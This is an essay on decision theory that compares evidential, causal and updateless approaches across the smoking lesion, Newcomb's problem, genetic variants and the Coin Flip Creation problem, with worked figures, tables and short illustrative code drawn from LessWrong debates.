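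In Skyrms's model, an agent who starts undecided sees a strong correlation between her choice and the box's contents, so she moves towards one-boxing. As she becomes more certain that she will one-box, the correlation weakens. With the usual payoffs, the two acts are equally good once a full box is only 0.001 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If she became any more certain, two-boxing would look better and she would move back towards it. She gets stuck just short of deciding to one-box, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. If she had started out nearly certain that she would take both boxes, the correlation would have been too weak to change her mind, and she would have two-boxed.

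Eells replied that an agent may feel an urgency to decide, which would keep her from remaining undecided. Huttegger objects that urgency has no place in EDT, so the reply amounts to a new theory, and he doubts that urgency alone would lead to two-boxing. He instead drops the link between the correlation and the agent's certainty about her choice. In his model, the correlation fades as she learns about her inclinations, whether or not she has made up her mind, and it does not come back. She may lean towards one box at first, but she reverses once the correlation is weak enough. From almost any starting point, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

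Huttegger calls his proposal modest because EDT and CDT can still disagree if the agent thinks she might not carry out her decisions. But his model removes the hope that Skyrms's seemed to offer one-boxers. If self-knowledge eventually eliminates every correlation between an agent's act and the state of the world, a sufficiently reflective EDT agent will smoke and two-box, as a CDT agent would.

### What goes wrong if EDT conditions on its own code

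Dai has said that the smoking lesion was a central motivation for UDT. While reading about the problem, he thought that EDT would solve it if the agent knew its source code and conditioned on that before deciding. He later said that this "doesn't quite work", but that it helped him formulate UDT. He did not explain why when he said this, so the two difficulties described below, one with the probabilities and one with the predictor, are a reconstruction.

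A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. Suppose that the agent's code returns "smoke" in the lesion problem, and that the agent knows everything that follows from the code. Then P(abstain | c) = 0, and the probability EDT needs in order to evaluate abstaining is

P(lesion | abstain, c) = P(lesion and abstain | c) / P(abstain | c) = 0/0

If an agent knows from its source code which act it will perform, EDT can assign a value to that act but not to the alternative, so it cannot compare them. The agent would also have to know its decision before making it. Jeffrey's version of the tickle defence faces nearly the same difficulty, since an agent who knows her final beliefs and desires and her decision rule can usually work out what she will do.

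A little randomness would remove this problem. If the program followed its decision 99% of the time and did the opposite 1% of the time, using a random number independent of the lesion, both acts would have a positive probability given the code. EDT could then compare them and would prefer smoking by 10, so Dai's idea would work for the lesion.

If the same program faces a predictor who has read its code but cannot foresee the random number, the forecast depends only on the code, which the program already knows. Taking one box because of the random number therefore does not make the opaque box more likely to be full. Conditional on the code, two-boxing is better by $1,000, so the program aims to two-box. The predictor sees this in the code and leaves the opaque box empty.

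For a deterministic program, the forecast is also fixed once the code and all its consequences are known. If an agent conditions on everything that follows from its code, its choice gives it no further evidence about the predictor or the lesion, so it loses the million. Eells's defence leads to the same result by conditioning on beliefs and desires instead of source code.

### Knowing the code without knowing its output

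UDT avoids both difficulties by distinguishing between knowing the code and knowing what it returns. A program can have its full source code in memory without having worked out its output, just as a person can read 123 × 456 without knowing the answer. The program's uncertainty is logical because the code determines the output, but the program has not yet calculated it.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two examples. In one, someone puts copies of a letter into two envelopes and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. If you have not read the letter, you can learn what is in the Mars envelope by opening the one on Venus. If you read the letter before it was copied, you have already observed the common cause, so you learn nothing new about one envelope's contents by opening the other.

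Suppose a factory sends one calculator to Venus and another to Mars, both set to calculate 123 × 456. Even if you inspect every component before they leave, as long as you haven't done the multiplication yourself, seeing 56,088 on the Venus calculator still tells you what the Mars calculator will show. By the ordinary rules of causal graphs, two things that do not affect each other should be independent once you know all their common causes. You have observed everything physical that the calculators have in common, but their results are still correlated, so Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs another variable for the unknown result of the calculation.

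The lesion is like the letter. It influenced the agent's choice by influencing the code, and the agent has read the code. The predictor is like the second calculator, because it computes the same thing as the agent, and the agent does not yet know the result. For an agent that knows its code but not its output, the probabilities are

P(lesion | output is "smoke", code) = P(lesion | output is "abstain", code)

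P(box full | output is "one-box", code) = 0.99

P(box full | output is "two-box", code) = 0.01

with the last two taken from a predictor that is right 99% of the time. An agent that uses these probabilities smokes and takes one box. Dai's algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* relies on the same separation, since it holds S fixed and varies only the supposition about what S returns.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* likewise represents the decision-maker as a computation and allows for uncertainty about other computations correlated with it. TDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and gives the same answer as CDT in Solomon's problem, another case in which an act is a sign of a bad condition but doesn't cause it.

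The table compares what an evidential agent does when it has different kinds of self-knowledge, assuming that the lesion acts only through the beliefs, desires or code in question.

| What the agent knows before choosing | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about itself | Abstains | One-boxes |
| Its beliefs and desires, as Eells assumes | Smokes | Two-boxes |
| Its deterministic code and everything that follows from it | Cannot compare the acts | Cannot compare the acts |
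| Its code, with a small random element in its choice | Smokes | Two-boxes |
| Its code but not its output | Smokes | One-boxes |

Only the last kind of self-knowledge gives the combination that readers usually attribute to UDT, in which the agent knows a good deal about its code but not one particular consequence of it. This makes the comparison between the lesion and the letter weaker than it looks, because someone who reads a letter knows what it says, while an agent that has read its code but not run it may have missed something relevant to the lesion.

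If the lesion works by adding a taste for cigarettes, it poses no difficulty, because the taste appears as a number in the utility function. The agent can look it up and adjust its probability of having the lesion without working out what it will do. But the lesion might instead favour programs that end up smoking, whatever their code looks like. An agent that could not tell from its code whether it was such a program would learn something about the lesion by supposing that its output is "smoke". An ideal reasoner would already have extracted that information from the code, but it would also know its output. For an agent with limited reasoning, EDT's threshold still applies, and the agent will abstain if the lesion is more than 0.10 more probable supposing "smoke" than supposing "abstain".

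## Whether the correlation can be discarded

An agent would not need these calculations if it could leave the lesion's correlation out of the problem from the start. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a LessWrong post meant to explain the theory without its AI background, interprets UDT as leaving the correlation out in this way.

### Wiping the slate clean

AlephNeil draws decision problems as trees. The agent chooses at a Player node, and chance decides at a Nature node. At an Omega node, the branch depends on the agent's strategy, even if the agent has not carried it out yet. A UDT agent picks the best strategy for the whole tree.

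AlephNeil distinguishes the smoking lesion from Newcomb's problem by what happens to the agent's code, though the two at first seem to share a decision tree, with a less reliable Omega in the lesion case. In Newcomb's problem, Omega may read the code but doesn't change it. The lesion makes people choose to smoke without changing their utility functions, and AlephNeil thinks this can only mean that the code was "partially written" before the agent had any control over it. A UDT agent would "wipe the slate clean", deleting the partially written code before deciding what code to write. This removes the correlation and replaces the Omega node with a Nature node, so the agent smokes.

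A commenter who otherwise praised the post thought that reframing the lesion to get the right answer "seems like cheating". The complaint is fair, because replacing an Omega node with a Nature node means assuming that the lesion does not depend on the agent's strategy, which is the point in dispute.

The post also departs from Dai's description by having the agent decide what code to write. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the code already exists and the agent asks what would follow from each output it might return. In the comments on AlephNeil's post, Vladimir Nesov similarly assumed that the agent receives a description of the world with a blank where its own code should go, and so cannot know what its code is. Dai replied that he had always intended the agent to know its code, using the kind of technique that lets a program print its own text, and that the S in his examples stands for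 one particular program. Nesov then withdrew the claim. If the agent were filling in a blank, no lesion could have influenced what went there, so the setup itself would rule out the correlation. But if S is a program that already exists, ignoring the lesion needs some other justification.

*Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017), a LessWrong post in defence of EDT, makes a related objection. An algorithm that rewrites its own source code is still a process with physical causes, so the rewriting can also be correlated with things that are not copies of the algorithm. If the lesion affects which agents wipe the slate and what they write on it afterwards, the correlation remains. AlephNeil's account therefore works only for agents in whom the lesion does not affect the slate-wiping part. But among those agents, the lesion makes no difference to who smokes, so there was no correlation to discard.

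### A study of people who decide differently

This suggests a better defence of ignoring the lesion, which is that the usual problem makes no sense for a population of agents who follow a decision theory. The Alignment Forum's entry *Smoking Lesion* calls the problem "needlessly confusing". Its statement of the problem doesn't explain how the people in the population decide.

The equations in Sjölander's model make the gap easy to see. In an ordinary population, he writes a person's act as

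A := f(G, ε)

where G is the lesion and ε is everything else that affects whether the person smokes. For somebody who follows EDT, the equation becomes

A := the act a with the highest E(U | A = a; M)

where U is utility and M is the person's own model of the world. G has dropped out, which is the formal counterpart of his point that a lesion can affect such people only through their beliefs or their decision theory.

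If everyone in a study ran the same program on the same input, they would all make the same choice, so a study with smoking rates of 90% and 10% must include people who decide in some other way.

Even for a single agent, the problem contradicts itself only if the lesion settles the act independently of the computation that is supposed to be choosing. Some readers argue that it contradicts itself regardless. One LessWrong commenter imagined a lesion that makes everyone who has it jump into an active volcano, and asked whether you should jump. He argued that you cannot both have a choice and have a lesion that makes it for you, and that a weaker correlation only makes the contradiction harder to notice. But something always causes a program's output, if only the programmer who wrote it, and a program that compares two options and returns one has chosen in the only sense a program can.

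The weaker argument does establish that some people in the study decide differently from the agent, but this alone doesn't make their health irrelevant to hers.

### Whose statistics apply to the agent

A *reference class* is the group whose statistics one applies to an individual case. An EDT agent who abstains because of the study treats herself as a random draw from all smokers if she smokes, and from all abstainers if she doesn't. Her critics, some of whom favor EDT, reply that these are the wrong classes, because if she smoked, it would be because her decision theory told her to, whereas the people in the study smoked for other reasons.

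A better reference class would be the people who run her program and face her choice. They all choose the same way, so if 20 out of 100 of them have the lesion, its probability is 0.2 whether the program returns "smoke" or "abstain". The expected utility of smoking is then 10 higher than that of abstaining.

The agent smokes only if she excludes the original subjects. Adding the people who run her program to the original study is not enough. If they all smoke, the enlarged study contains 360 smokers, 200 of them with the lesion, and 740 abstainers, 20 of them with the lesion. The probability of having the lesion is then 0.56 for smokers and 0.03 for abstainers, so EDT recommends abstaining. Even if people running her program vastly outnumbered everyone else, the probability for smokers would fall only to about 0.2. The gap of 0.17 would exceed EDT's threshold of 0.10 with these payoffs, so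 she would still abstain.

Neal gives a condition for Newcomb's problem that helps to decide when the correlation can be discarded. Given the participant's act, nothing else she knows, including private facts about herself and how her deliberation is going, should change her probability that the predictor was right. In the lesion case, an agent can likewise use the study's figures only if the rest of what she knows leaves them unchanged. A program that knows it is running S fails this condition, because it knows that everyone else running S on this input makes the same choice, with or without the lesion. A person with little idea why she does things might well meet it.

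The narrow class contains no useful data. Suppose that smoking protected people with the lesion, lowering their risk of cancer from 100% to 90%. In the original study, 162 of the 260 smokers would get cancer, compared with 20 of the 740 abstainers, so smoking would look deadly although it helped. An agent who took these rates at face value would wrongly avoid smoking. An agent who looked only at people running S could not discover the benefit either, because she could never compare smokers with abstainers. To learn from the study, an agent has to keep the link between smoking and survival among people with the lesion, but drop the link between smoking and having the lesion.

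EDT's formula doesn't specify which link to drop, whereas a CDT agent uses a causal graph to decide. Defenders of EDT answer that generalising from data to one's own case is a separate task, that every decision theory needs a model for it, and that an EDT agent can use the same causal model once she has it. They are right that she can, but then the causal model determines which link she drops, and people usually credit CDT with that.

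Critics of EDT also argue that its advice undermines itself, since the correlation would vanish if everyone followed it. Suppose everyone decides to abstain, but 1% of people with the lesion and 1% of those without it smoke by accident. A fifth of these accidental smokers would have the lesion, the same share as among abstainers, so smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion and EDT would recommend it. If everyone then decided to smoke, with the same rate of accidents, EDT would still recommend smoking, so only the advice to abstain undermines itself.

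This result depends on the cause of the slips. If the only people who still smoke are those whom the lesion compels, then every smoker has the lesion. Smoking is therefore very bad news, and following EDT's advice to abstain never removes the reason for it. EDT's advice can be stable in such a population and still be wrong.

### When the lesion acts after the program

Suppose the lesion does nothing until the program has returned its output. It then makes 90% of the people who have it smoke, whatever the output was. Everybody else acts on the output. As a world-program, with `roll` a random number between 0 and 1, the problem is:

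```
def forced(gene, roll):
    health = -100 if gene == "lesion" else 0
    compelled = gene == "lesion" and roll < 0.9
    smokes = compelled or S("cigarette") == "smoke"
    return health + 10 if smokes else health
```

If S returns "smoke", everybody smokes and the average is 10 − 20 = −10. If S returns "abstain", the lesion still compels 18% of people to smoke, and their enjoyment adds 1.8 to the average, making it 1.8 − 20 = −18.2. A UDT agent therefore returns "smoke".

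| Output of S | Score | Probability of the lesion, given the output | Probability of the lesion, given the output and that the agent smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smoke" | −10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "abstain" | −18.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The act can be strong evidence of the lesion even though the output is no evidence of it. An agent who returns "abstain" and then finds a cigarette in her mouth can be certain that she has the lesion. If she expects to return "abstain" and applies EDT to her acts, smoking scores −90 and abstaining about −2.4, so she confirms her plan to abstain. Comparing acts is a mistake because she does not fully control whether she abstains. She can settle only the output, and EDT gives the same scores as UDT when it compares outputs.

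This version can also reproduce the original study almost exactly. Suppose 10% of people decide to smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Then 10% of people without it smoke. Among people with it, 10% smoke by choice, and the lesion compels 90% of the rest, for a total of 91%. So a population in which the lesion never influences anyone's decision can have nearly the same smoking rates that lead an EDT agent to abstain. She cannot tell from the figures alone whether her decision is evidence of anything.

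A commenter on *Did EDT get it right all along?* made a similar objection to a different thought experiment, saying that "your action has been divorced from your intended action". Another replied that this happens all the time, as when people decide to work and then waste the afternoon. Both remarks apply here, because the case is realistic enough but a decision theory can advise only on the part the agent decides.

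A UDT agent doesn't discard the correlation in this problem. The world-program includes the lesion's effect on smoking, which raises the score of "abstain" from −20 to −18.2, but not by enough to change the decision. Someone who discarded the correlation would have reached the right decision with the wrong score. If the compulsion had carried its own penalty that depended on the output, they might have got the decision wrong too.

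### The two-boxing gene

Caspar Oesterheld's *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a case in which it is much harder to separate the act from the decision. In this case, a study has found that most two-boxers in problems like this one have a certain gene, and that one-boxers do not. Omega looks at the agent's DNA instead of simulating the agent, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the gene is absent. The other box holds $1,000 as usual.

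Oesterheld guesses that most LessWrong readers would take one box. He points out that the problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, and as a similar case of Yudkowsky's in which a gene called CGTA causes throat abscesses and also inclines people to chew gum. The extra $1,000 corresponds to the pleasure of smoking, and the missing million corresponds to the disease. Omega assigns the money according to the person's genes and does little else, so it could be left out of the causal diagram.

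If the problems are the same, people's differing intuitions about them need an explanation. Oesterheld suspects that readers of the medical versions silently assume a tickle that they could notice and override. Nobody imagines that CGTA affects what a person thinks about decision theory, but the two-boxing gene might. It could make people comfortable with CDT, sure that they don't have the gene, or inclined to read studies about it in a particular way. The agent knows only that the gene leads to two-boxing in the end.

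Oesterheld also answers the easiest reference-class reply, which came from commenters who said they would take both boxes if the people in the study had been careless or had not known about the correlation. He says the researchers could have told their subjects that an earlier study existed, which would have put them in the agent's position. One commenter compared such a study to a simulation, because people who reason as the agent does, from the same information, show what the agent is likely to do. Their results are harder to dismiss the more closely they match the agent.

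Another commenter replied with an example in which every AI has a constant named TMP3 in its source code. AIs in which it is true tend to one-box, AIs in which it is false tend to two-box, and Omega looks only at this constant when deciding whether to fill the opaque box. An AI that can read its own code can look up the value and take both boxes whatever it finds, gaining an extra $1,000. The commenter's opponent insisted that an AI whose code makes it one-box will one-box, however free it feels while deciding. The two seem to have had different constants in mind. A constant that plays no part in the AI's deliberation is starting data, like the gene table in the lesion program, while one that settles the result is nearly a record of the output. The commenter who gave the example admitted that he might one-box after all, because his own argument hadn't fully convinced him.

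### Dai's analysis

Dai answered Oesterheld by asking how Omega chooses which gene to look at. He imagined two collections of possible worlds. In one, UDT agents take one box, so the only genes correlated with two-boxing are those that produce compulsions or lead people to use unrelated decision procedures. In the other, UDT agents take both boxes, so genes that incline people towards UDT are also correlated with two-boxing. Only one of these collections is logically possible, because the UDT algorithm has only one actual output. A UDT agent in effect chooses which collection is real by choosing that output.

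Suppose first that in each world Omega picks a human gene at random and fills the box for anyone who lacks it. The agent happens to live in a world where the gene Omega picked is correlated with two-boxing. Let q be the share of UDT agents, across all the worlds, who find $1,000,000 in the box. Their choice affects neither their genes nor Omega's random pick, so q is the same whether they one-box or two-box. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so a UDT agent takes both boxes.

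Suppose instead that Omega looks for the most common gene correlated with two-boxing. Suppose also that 30% of people have a gene that makes them UDT agents, another 10% have a gene that compels them to two-box, and everyone else one-boxes. If UDT agents one-box, only the compulsion gene is correlated with two-boxing, so Omega checks for that gene and 90% of people find the million, including every UDT agent. If UDT agents two-box, their own gene becomes the most common one correlated with two-boxing. Omega then checks for their gene instead, so only 70% of people find the million, and each UDT agent leaves with $1,000.

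This happens only if the UDT gene is common. If only 5% of people had it, Omega would check for the compulsion gene whatever UDT agents did. They would get the million either way, and two-boxing would add $1,000.

| How Omega picks the gene | UDT agents one-box | UDT agents two-box |
|---|---|---|
| At random | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Most common gene correlated with two-boxing, 30% have the UDT gene | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
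| Most common gene correlated with two-boxing, 5% have the UDT gene | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the second row, Omega never reads any agent's reasoning, but its search depends on what the UDT algorithm returns. *Did EDT get it right all along?* describes the genes in this case as an indirect "simulation" of the algorithm. An agent who discarded the correlation because it came from a gene would lose $999,000.

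Oesterheld replied that Dai's random Omega had changed the problem. He had meant Omega to look at the two-boxing gene, or more realistically at the gene most commonly correlated with two-boxing, and in that case one-boxing seemed better to him too. If Omega mostly looked at irrelevant genes, he doubted that the problem still resembled Newcomb's. Dai said he had wanted a closer match to the medical cases, where one gene is linked to both gum-chewing and abscesses by coincidence. Nothing searched the genome for genes common among gum-chewers and then gave those people abscesses, so there is no search that refusing gum could influence.

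Oesterheld still could not see the difference. He said the body always reads CGTA, just as Omega always reads the two-boxing gene, and the rest of the DNA affects only things like the size of your nose. But Dai's distinction is about why a particular gene matters, not how reliably it is read. The body would read CGTA even if everyone with it had refused gum, whereas an Omega that selects a gene for its correlation with two-boxing might have read a different gene if people had chosen differently.

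Oesterheld's other reply is harder to answer. He suggested that a UDT agent could, by refusing gum, settle that other UDT agents refuse it, and so whether their genes contain CGTA. This wouldn't apply to an agent who knew that CGTA had no effect on how it resolved the problem. But the usual story doesn't include this knowledge, and an EDT agent who had it would also chew gum.

The reply fails if people with and without CGTA all run the same program, because they all make the same choice and refusing gum does not separate the two groups. The reply is stronger if CGTA affects who runs the program. Dai's analysis allows for genes that make people UDT agents, but in his medical case he assumes that the distribution of these genes doesn't depend on what UDT agents do. Oesterheld asks whether the agent is entitled to assume this.

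### What a UDT agent ignores by rule

Dai's formula holds only the weights on the world-programs and their starting data fixed by rule. Everything else is calculated, which is why the million cancels out when Omega picks a gene at random but can determine which choice is better when Omega looks for the most common one.

A rule that told agents to ignore lesions would sometimes give a different answer from UDT. Suppose Omega examines each person's program before birth, and gives the lesion to 69% of those whose program will return "smoke" but only 3% of those whose program will return "abstain". With 260 smokers and 740 abstainers, a survey would find the same rates as in the original problem, and examining the lesion would not reveal where it came from. But in the world-program, `gene` would now depend on S. Smoking would score −59 and abstaining −3, as they do under EDT, so a UDT agent would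 abstain.

AlephNeil's Nature node is correct when the lesion belongs among the starting data, which the agent has to determine from the lesion's history. UDT contains no method for doing this. Even when the lesion came first and no predictor was involved, the rule assumes that the same program could have existed with or without the lesion. *Did EDT get it right all along?* introduces the Coin Flip Creation problem, in which a coin toss determines both the contents of the box and how the agent will choose. Holding the coin fixed while varying the output therefore produces combinations that could never occur.

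## When the correlated cause wrote the program

Johannes Treutlein devised the Coin Flip Creation problem, the main example in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, to leave less doubt about where the correlation comes from. Omega tells you that it flipped a fair coin on the day it created you. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you so that you would one-box in this problem and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, Omega made you so that you would two-box and left the opaque box empty. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual. You don't know how Omega fixed your choice. It may have put EDT or CDT into your source code, or added a single hard-coded rule to an otherwise ordinary brain.

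The coin plays the part of a lesion that helps determine the agent's program, except that its influence is now complete. Only two of the four combinations of coin and choice can occur:

| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (never happens) |
| Tails | $0 (never happens) | $1,000 |

For an EDT agent, one-boxing means the coin landed heads and two-boxing means it landed tails, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. An agent that holds the coin fixed at even odds values one-boxing at 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000 and two-boxing at 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, so it takes both boxes. Each of these sums gives half its weight to a combination of coin result and choice that Omega has ruled out.

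Before the flip, the expected payoff is 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500. No decision can change this figure, because the coin also determines the decision.

Treutlein notes that the problem remains if Omega's method is imperfect. If the agent makes the choice Omega intended with probability r, EDT favours one-boxing whenever r is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. The expected value before the flip is $500,500 for every r, because the two possible departures from Omega's intended choice are equally likely and offset each other. Two-boxing on heads gains the agent $1,000, and one-boxing on tails loses $1,000.

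### The objection to UDT

AlephNeil pictures a UDT agent as one that wipes its slate clean, but Treutlein objects that the coin can influence the wiping too. An agent that reasons as if it had escaped the coin's influence will two-box, and everyone who two-boxes has an empty box. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help either, because before the flip there is a 50% chance of becoming each kind of agent, and nothing can change that.

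Knowing its source code doesn't help this agent the way it helped the smoker, who could look up her taste for cigarettes. The programs Omega builds on heads may differ from those it builds on tails only in what they return, and the agent hasn't yet worked out what it returns. If it then supposes that it returns "one-box", it can infer that the coin landed heads.

Treutlein thinks that logical theories will not make this inference, because uncertainty about the agent's output doesn't seem to be the same as uncertainty about a coin. The two uncertainties are different, but under the rules of the problem, anyone who learned the output would know how the coin landed. The dispute is over whether an agent that supposes a different output should also suppose that the coin landed differently.

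In Dai's format, the problem might look like this:

```
def creation(coin):
    program = A if coin == "heads" else B
    box = 1000000 if coin == "heads" else 0
    return box if program("boxes") == "one-box" else box + 1000
```

The agent's code S is one of two different programs, A and B. If S is B, supposing that S one-boxes lowers the tails payoff from $1,000 to $0 and doesn't change the heads run, so one-boxing scores $500,000 and two-boxing $500,500. If S is A, one-boxing scores $500,500 and two-boxing $501,000. Two-boxing is better by $500 in both cases, so S two-boxes. But Omega guaranteed that A would one-box, so S must have been B, and its box is empty. Treutlein expected this result.

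He was not sure, however, that UDT works this way. He thought a UDT agent might one-box because Omega would never put a one-boxing program into a tails world. He asked why the same agent wouldn't then refuse to smoke, since, as far as he could see, the coin causes two-boxing just as the gene causes smoking.

### Whether EDT earns the million

One commenter answered Treutlein with a story about three gurus who teach orphans CDT, EDT and a logical decision theory, respectively. Omega flips a coin six times, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each guru one heads child and one tails child. The CDT guru's pupils both try to take two boxes. The tails child succeeds, but the heads child finds that she has mysteriously taken one box and won the million. The EDT guru's pupils both try to take one box, but the tails child mysteriously takes two. The third guru's pupils also split evenly. Each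 pair earns $1,001,000, or $500,500 per child, so none of the theories deserves credit for the million.

Treutlein replied that Omega's children would not find their hands disobeying them. If the gurus could change how a child decides, their lessons would destroy the correlation. Omega must therefore have allowed for the gurus, perhaps by making the tails children unable to see the appeal of one-boxing. He suggested, half in jest, that the commenter's own resistance to EDT might be a sign that the coin had landed tails. He also pointed out that one could tell a similar story about Newcomb's problem, in which Omega made its prediction ten years ago and you have visited a guru since. You would still feel free to choose, and Omega would have taken the guru into account.

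The commenter thought this depended on what Omega had predicted. If Omega predicted how you would handle this exact problem, including the effect of the lessons, your decision and the prediction are still linked, and you should one-box. If it predicted only what your younger self would have done in the standard problem, they are no longer linked, and you should two-box.

Treutlein is right that the story changes the problem. It separates what the children decide from what they do, so their decisions are no longer evidence about the coin. If the lessons did control the children's choices, no guru could have a matched pair, because all of a guru's pupils would choose alike. The three heads children would have to go to gurus who teach one-boxing. Suppose they all go to the EDT guru. His pupils would then average $1,000,000 and everyone else's $1,000. EDT wouldn't deserve credit for that gap,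 because the six children would still earn $3,003,000 between them, just as in the original story. If the EDT guru began to teach two-boxing, Omega would have to send the heads children to another guru, and they would be just as rich. So the commenter's conclusion about credit still holds, even though the story doesn't fit the problem.

Philosophers have argued similarly about Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions, and argues that CDT has a good response to the taunt. Applied to Omega's coin, the distinction favours two-boxing. The heads agent could have had $1,001,000 but left $1,000 behind, while the tails agent could have had only $1,000 and took it. But this assumes that two-boxing on heads is an opportunity,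 and an evidential theorist will say that nobody ever has it.

An evidential theorist can also question why the value before the flip matters, since no agent in the problem exists at that time. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) supports this reasoning with different examples. DiGiovanni holds that an EDT agent should choose the best available action given everything it knows. If it can commit to a policy in advance, it should commit to the one that looks best then. But if it is "born into" counterfactual mugging with no chance to commit, it has no reason to pay. The agents in Coin Flip Creation are literally born into their problem. On this view, an EDT agent need not care that every theory looked equally good before the flip. This removes an objection to EDT but doesn't show that EDT is right, because a CDT agent can also reason from its present position,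 and it takes both boxes.

### How a UDT agent might one-box

Another commenter on Treutlein's post, who had spent years working on UDT, thought that a self-interested UDT agent would one-box. In some versions of the theory, the agent chooses by proving what each output implies. The agent can prove from the rules of Coin Flip Creation that if it one-boxes, the box contains $1,000,000. It doesn't have to prove that the money is there or that it will one-box. The commenter thought an altruistic agent would be indifferent.

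Treutlein had reached the same conclusion about altruists by supposing that Omega uses a quantum coin, which lands heads in half of all worlds and tails in the other half. Half the agents get the million whatever happens, and an agent's choice affects only which half it belongs to. An agent that cares about all of them equally has no reason to prefer either half. But Treutlein had guessed that a selfish UDT agent would two-box, and the commenter disagreed.

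Vladimir Nesov explained more fully how one-boxing could make sense. He described UDT as having three phases, in which the agent identifies the events it controls, chooses a strategy by its consequences, and then acts. In Coin Flip Creation, the choice of strategy affects the first phase. A program that two-boxes can't exist in the heads world, because Omega would have put a different program there. The agent is therefore choosing which world to inhabit, and the world with the million seems better.

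In a variation on the world-program, Omega works out what each program in a large stock will return, then installs a one-boxing program on heads and a two-boxing program on tails. The coin is as random as before, but S can now run only on heads if it one-boxes and only on tails if it two-boxes. Suppose Omega uses S whenever it can. An agent that counts only the winnings of whoever is running S then gets 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 from one-boxing and 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 from two-boxing. These are half of EDT's figures because S appears in only one of the two runs. An agent that counts everyone's winnings gets $500,500 either way.

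Nesov added that an agent told how the coin landed should do whatever that result requires. One-boxing on hearing "heads" and two-boxing on hearing "tails" lets the same program exist in both worlds. With the figures above, this policy would be worth $500,500 to a selfish agent, $500 more than always one-boxing.

The proof-based reply and the stock of programs justify one-boxing in different ways. With the stock of programs, UDT one-boxes because Omega has examined S's output. The proof requires only that the rules guarantee a match between the choice and the coin, however Omega achieves it. A lesion found in all smokers and no abstainers would satisfy the same condition, so a proof-based agent would refuse to smoke. And if Omega's method fails 1% of the time, the agent can no longer prove that one-boxing leads to the million. At best it can prove something about probabilities, and it then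 faces the original dispute over whether to condition on its output or hold the coin fixed.

Treutlein asked the commenter whether one could prove that abstainers are less likely to have the gene. The commenter would answer only if Treutlein restated the lesion problem in terms of Omega and specified whether the agent was selfish. Treutlein replied that Coin Flip Creation was meant to do that, and that the lesion problem would probably stop being an argument against EDT once somebody specified it fully.

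Treutlein made a bolder suggestion to Nesov, that by abstaining, a UDT agent might make it more likely that it exists in a world where it lacks the gene. He argued that if the people in the study were UDT agents who knew what this agent knows, their genes and their smoking could hardly be correlated unless this were so. If they decided in some other way, the study would describe the wrong reference class, and UDT and EDT agents would both smoke. Treutlein suspected that a UDT agent that took account of where it exists would behave like an updateless version of EDT. He would have welcomed this, because he thought EDT would be easier to formalise.

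This depends on what the agent may infer from its own existence. Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* (2017) gives an example in which that inference changes what you should do under EDT. There are two possible worlds, only one of which is real, and each contains a similar agent with a button. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility in world 1 and destroys 50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 counts as you. If the agent in world 2 also counts as you, you shouldn't press under EDT. If it doesn't, your existence shows that world 2 isn't real, so pressing is safe.

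Oesterheld doubts that there is any objective fact about whether a physical process runs a particular algorithm. He therefore considers a form of EDT that avoids the question by adding an imaginary, non-physical agent to every possible world. The real agent reasons as if it were the imaginary one, so it never rules out a world on the grounds that it would not exist there, and it never presses the button. Oesterheld says it is unclear what this theory recommends in Coin Flip Creation, though he thinks ordinary EDT gets the problem right. One reason is that the imaginary agent is present whether the coin lands heads or tails, so its choice to one-box need not be evidence of heads. To infer from "this program one-boxes" that the coin landed heads, an agent must also assume that Omega built this program.

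### Whether there is anything to decide

Heighn argues in *No, EDT did not get it right all along* (2022) that Coin Flip Creation is not a proper decision problem, so no theory can get it right or wrong. You can't say what you should choose, only that you will one-box on heads and two-box on tails, because Omega made you that way. Left alone, an agent using FDT would two-box. On heads, Omega has replaced it with a one-boxer, so there is no FDT agent left to assess. On tails, it takes $1,000 instead of nothing, which is the best it can do because the coin flip that left the other box empty took place before the agent existed.

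Treutlein had anticipated this objection. He argued that physics determines everyone's choices, and that knowing this doesn't help us make them. The choice in Newcomb's problem is just as determined. Even an agent that knew its entire source code would have to treat its own output as uncertain while it deliberated. But he conceded that an outside observer would just see Omega forcing you to make one choice or the other, and that nobody would flip a coin before deciding which theory to build into an AI.

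Heighn has no objection to determinism. In Newcomb's problem, it makes sense to ask what decision procedure you would want to run, and the answer is a procedure that takes one box, since Omega may have simulated it. In Coin Flip Creation, the coin decides what procedure you run, so the question has no answer. A commenter on Heighn's post argued that you can normally imagine an agent asking you what to do and then doing it. A deterministic agent can respond to advice, but Omega has built these agents to ignore it. The commenter hesitated to call them agents at all, but Heighn thought that they could be agents if Omega had given them a decision theory that produced the required choice.

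Abram Demski proposed a more general test in his comments on William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Anyone who poses a decision problem should have a definite way to put different agents into it and measure how well they do. Coin Flip Creation fails this test because you can't choose an agent and run it through both sides of the coin. As one of Treutlein's readers remarked, Omega can't put someone who always one-boxes into the problem, at least not on tails. Demski did not think failing the test always counts against a problem, because some decision theories do well by making bad situations impossible for the agents that use them.

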